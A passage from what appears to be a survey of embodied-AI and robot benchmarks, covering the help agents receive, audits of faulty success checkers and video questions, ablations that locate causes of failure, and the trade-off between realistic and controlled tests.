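Nguyen and colleagues point out this confound and suggest varying object size and image resolution separately. One test would show Gemma the 100-block scenes at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which gives each block about as many pixels as in a six-block scene at 256. If Gemma found most of the blocks, their small size was the problem. The reverse test would shrink the six-block photographs to about 63 pixels across. If Gemma still read them well, small blocks alone couldn't explain its failure on the crowded scenes.

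### What help do the agents get?

Designers also make tasks easier on purpose. Without some help, a realistic test may produce nothing but zeros, or failures that nobody can explain. Each kind of help takes something out of the test:

| Benchmark | Help the agent gets | What the score no longer tests |
|---|---|---|
| BW-PO | a list of the blocks | noticing which objects exist and naming them consistently |
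| BW-PO | the available actions (planner) or a ready-made action model for the classical planner (formalizer and perceiver) | working out what actions do |
| ViPlan's household tasks | facts about things out of view | searching and remembering |
| ViPlan's household tasks | labelled boxes around identical objects | keeping track of which copy is which |
| ALFRED-Multi | only images that show at least one object the task needs | deciding where to look and ignoring irrelevant views |
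| AA-Robotics-Sim | five practice episodes per task, from which the model keeps its notes and code | coping with an unfamiliar task at the first attempt |

The help in ALFRED-Multi is less obvious than the rest. He and colleagues chose the images by working backwards from a known solution, so the model does not have to search for useful views. A good score does not show whether it would have found them by itself.

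Some help is realistic. Merler and colleagues note that in practice a person could tell a robot about things it can't see, as the simulator does in ViPlan. Other help requires an extra ability. In AA-Robotics-Sim, practice lets a model get used to the robot's body, but the score then also depends on how good the model's notes are. A model may fail a test scene because it moves badly or because it wrote down the wrong lesson from practice.

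Giving models help also makes scores hard to compare across benchmarks. BW-PO gives the model a list of objects, but in Blocksworld-Real the model has to make its own, so a higher score on BW-PO could be due to the list alone.

### Faulty tasks and faulty checkers

Sometimes an agent fails because the task is broken. In a simulator, a short program called a success checker decides whether the robot carried out the instruction. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited the checkers of 142 tasks in three benchmarks of simulated robot arms.

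For each task, a language model described what the instruction required and, separately, what the checker's code accepted. It then proposed up to four situations in which the two might differ, built them in the simulator, and ran the original checker. A second model, which did not see the code, judged from pictures whether the robot had carried out the instruction. The first model proposed 568 situations. The checker gave the predicted verdict in 183 of them, and 61 defects remained after the visual review and the removal of duplicates. Two people checked all 61 and agreed that each was a defect.

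| Benchmark | Faulty tasks | Checker accepts a failure | Checker rejects a success | All defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 25 | 20 | 11 | 31 |
| RoboCasa365 | 13 | 17 | 1 | 18 |
| RoboDojo | 11 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| All three | 49 | 40 | 21 | 61 |

About a third of the tasks had a defect. The true share may be higher, because the audit could find only defects that the model proposed. In RoboTwin, a checker counted a mouse as placed on its stand while the gripper still held it 21 cm above. The checker tested only the mouse's horizontal position and whether the program had told the gripper to open. In RoboDojo, a checker rejected a digit 8 that was upside down, although an 8 looks the same either way up.

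Song and colleagues then repaired the checkers and scored the same robot runs again. On RoboDojo, the policy VPP's score rose from 30% to 39%, and the weakest policy's rose from 1% to 5.5%. On RoboTwin, all five policies' scores fell by 2.7 to 3.9 points. The published rankings of the policies didn't change on any of the three benchmarks.

Scores on single tasks changed much more. On a task of placing a stapler on a pad, the policy Evo-1 scored zero under the original checker but succeeded in most episodes under the repaired one. Evo-1 could place the stapler, but left it a few degrees off an angle that the original checker required and the instruction never mentions. The original checker also made equally large errors in the other direction by passing failed attempts. On a task that requires ringing a bell, the policy X-VLA fell from 95% to 20% under the repaired checker because it usually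 stopped above the bell without touching it.

In *Faster and Better?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied methods that speed up a robot policy's responses by approximating its calculations. These methods add no new ability, so when the faster version beats the original, either the approximation happens to help or something is wrong with the test. They traced these cases to 22 bugs and 4 design limitations in seven benchmarks.

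Some of the bugs made tasks impossible or pointless. In one task from LIBERO-PRO, a modified version of LIBERO, the instruction was to turn on the stove, but the checker required it to be off. In another, the program changed the room without moving the objects, so they fell from mid-air and bounced off the table. RoboCasa sometimes used the same counter as the starting point and the destination, so the task was complete before the robot moved. In one RoboDojo task, the instruction was to put the remaining objects in a drawer, but no objects remained.

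These faults can also reorder the results within a task. In one LIBERO-PRO task, fixing the bugs raised the original policy's success rate by 52.8 points and moved it from last place to first among the versions tested. In a RoboTwin task, the original policy was 21 points behind a faster version when object masses were unrealistic, and 5 points ahead once they were corrected. This is consistent with the stable rankings that Song and colleagues found, because they compared different policies over many tasks, where a few faulty tasks have less influence.

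Questions about videos can also be faulty. *ReVSI* (2026) requires each question to be answerable, and its answer correct, from the images the model receives. It finds that VSI-Bench, the set of video questions about rooms, often fails this requirement. Some of its answers come from imperfect 3D scans, which miss objects clearly visible in the video or get their sizes wrong. Many models also receive only 16 to 64 frames of a video, and the object in the question may not appear in any of them. *ReVSI* recommends at least 64 frames, but even then some questions about the order in which objects appear have no correct answer.

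With new labels for 381 scenes and rewritten questions, the commercial models scored the same or higher, while open models' scores fell by up to 40% on some tasks. The old benchmark had understated the gap between them. Part of the open models' drop may come from harder questions, because the new version also removes many questions that models could guess. *ReSTI* (2026) reports similar problems in another video benchmark, STI-Bench, including questions missing necessary details and incorrect time stamps.

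Broken tasks are common outside robotics too. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited 150 failures by agents that operate computers and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, mostly because the checker had rejected acceptable behaviour. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found major problems in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The rate was lowest in mathematics, at 13.2%, where a task usually needs only a question and a numerical answer, and it tended to rise with the complexity of the environment and the grading. Both are complex in embodied benchmarks, so their rate of faults is probably high.

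### Finding the cause of a failure

One way to find out what makes a task hard is to change one factor and keep the task the same. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) does this with the robot's setup in the LIBERO tasks, for example by moving a camera or introducing timing faults. Nine policies succeed in 93% to 98% of the standard episodes. For the eight that ran on all four groups of tasks, average success falls to 77% under medium changes and 51% under the largest. Moving the camera lowers success the most. Harder planning can't explain the drop, because the tasks are the same. The benchmark doesn't measure the effect of two problems occurring at once, which is common on a real robot.

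Another way is to replace one stage of the agent's work with the correct answer. In ESI-BENCH, the benchmark of questions about simulated rooms, Hong and colleagues gave models the views that reveal the answer, to separate poor exploration from poor perception. They also replaced the images with descriptions of the scene in 3D. One set came from a program that reconstructs the scene from images, and the other from the simulator's exact data. Here are the percentages of correct answers on two kinds of question when the agent could explore:

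| Question | Gemini 3.1 with images | With reconstructed 3D | With exact 3D | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many objects are there, with some partly hidden? | 10 | 13 | 83 | 53 |
| What shape do the objects form? | 28 | 19 | 88 | 74 |

Exact positions raise Gemini's score on these questions from 10% to 83%, so its main trouble here is getting the geometry from the images. The reconstructed version hardly helps with counting and lowers scores on the shape questions, because the reconstruction has errors. With exact data, Gemini did better than people who explored the same scenes, which suggests that the data included things that are hard to see even with good eyesight. Perfect eyesight alone would therefore bring a smaller gain.

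The gains from such substitutions don't add up to the total shortfall either. Suppose an agent reads the scene correctly half the time and plans correctly half the time, so it succeeds in 25% of tasks. Correct perception alone would raise this to 50%, and so would correct planning alone. Together, these two gains account for only 50 of the 75 points the agent is missing. The other 25 points appear only when both stages improve, so they don't belong to either one alone.

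Human scores help show whether a task is reasonable. Three people checked every question in ESI-BENCH for correctness and for whether an agent could answer it. But human volunteers who received the right views correctly answered only 62% of the questions about long routes through a building, compared with 91% of those about whether objects touch. GPT-5 scored 50% on the route questions with the same views. The 12-point gap to people describes its weakness more fairly than the 50-point gap to a perfect score, and some of the route questions may be unclear.

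Solvability checks are meant to remove impossible tasks before models are scored on them. For ViPlan's household tasks, Merler and colleagues ran a classical planner with the complete state to confirm that a plan existed. For NativeEmbodied, the household benchmark without a "find" command, Peng and colleagues ran a strong model five times on each candidate task. People then reviewed the tasks it failed all five times and removed the infeasible ones.

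This catches tasks that can't be done, but it would often miss a checker that rejects only some good solutions, because the model might still pass once in five attempts. The same process also removed tasks that the model always passed and people judged too easy. That is a sensible way to avoid a saturated benchmark, but low scores on the remaining tasks are partly a result of this selection and shouldn't be taken as the typical success rate on household tasks.

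An agent that misunderstands an unclear instruction can fail however well it plans, so instructions need checking as well as tasks. *EmbodiedBench* (2025), which bases 300 household tasks on ALFRED, reports that some of ALFRED's original instructions are of low quality.

### Realistic tests or controlled ones?

He and colleagues argue that benchmarks should include real photographs, poor lighting, blur, objects that hide one another, and several views, citing earlier work in which vision models did worse under such conditions. A test on clean computer-made images would overstate how well these models would do on a robot. Bhamidipaty and colleagues' results support this, since Claude models behaved differently with a simulated robot than in text, and the written test did not predict the difference. In Messick's terms, such tests are too narrow and leave out part of the ability they are meant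 to measure.

The argument for controlled tests is that failures on realistic tasks are hard to diagnose. When a model has to see, combine views and plan in one step, a bad plan gives little indication of which part went wrong. BW-PO's depth set is artificial, but it isolates one difficulty. This let Nguyen and colleagues show that the open models read each photograph well but failed to combine the views, and fix the problem by having a program combine them. They add that many real robots have fixed cameras, so a test with fixed views is less unrealistic than it seems.

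Realistic tests also take more work to maintain. A kitchen with hundreds of objects can start in an impossible state in many more ways than a table with six blocks. According to *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction*, automated tools for building benchmarks often don't reduce the total work, because they move the effort from writing tasks to checking them.

Which kind of test is better depends on what the score is for. Someone deciding whether to put a robot in a care home needs to know how often it gets the whole job right, whatever causes the failures, while someone deciding what to improve needs to know the causes. The two kinds work best together on the same task, with a realistic version to measure the overall success rate and copies that each remove one difficulty. If a robot fetches a mug 20% of the time, but 80% of the time when it starts in front of the open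 cupboard, searching deserves attention first. If the second figure is 25%, better searching can add only about 5 points unless the robot also drops fewer mugs.
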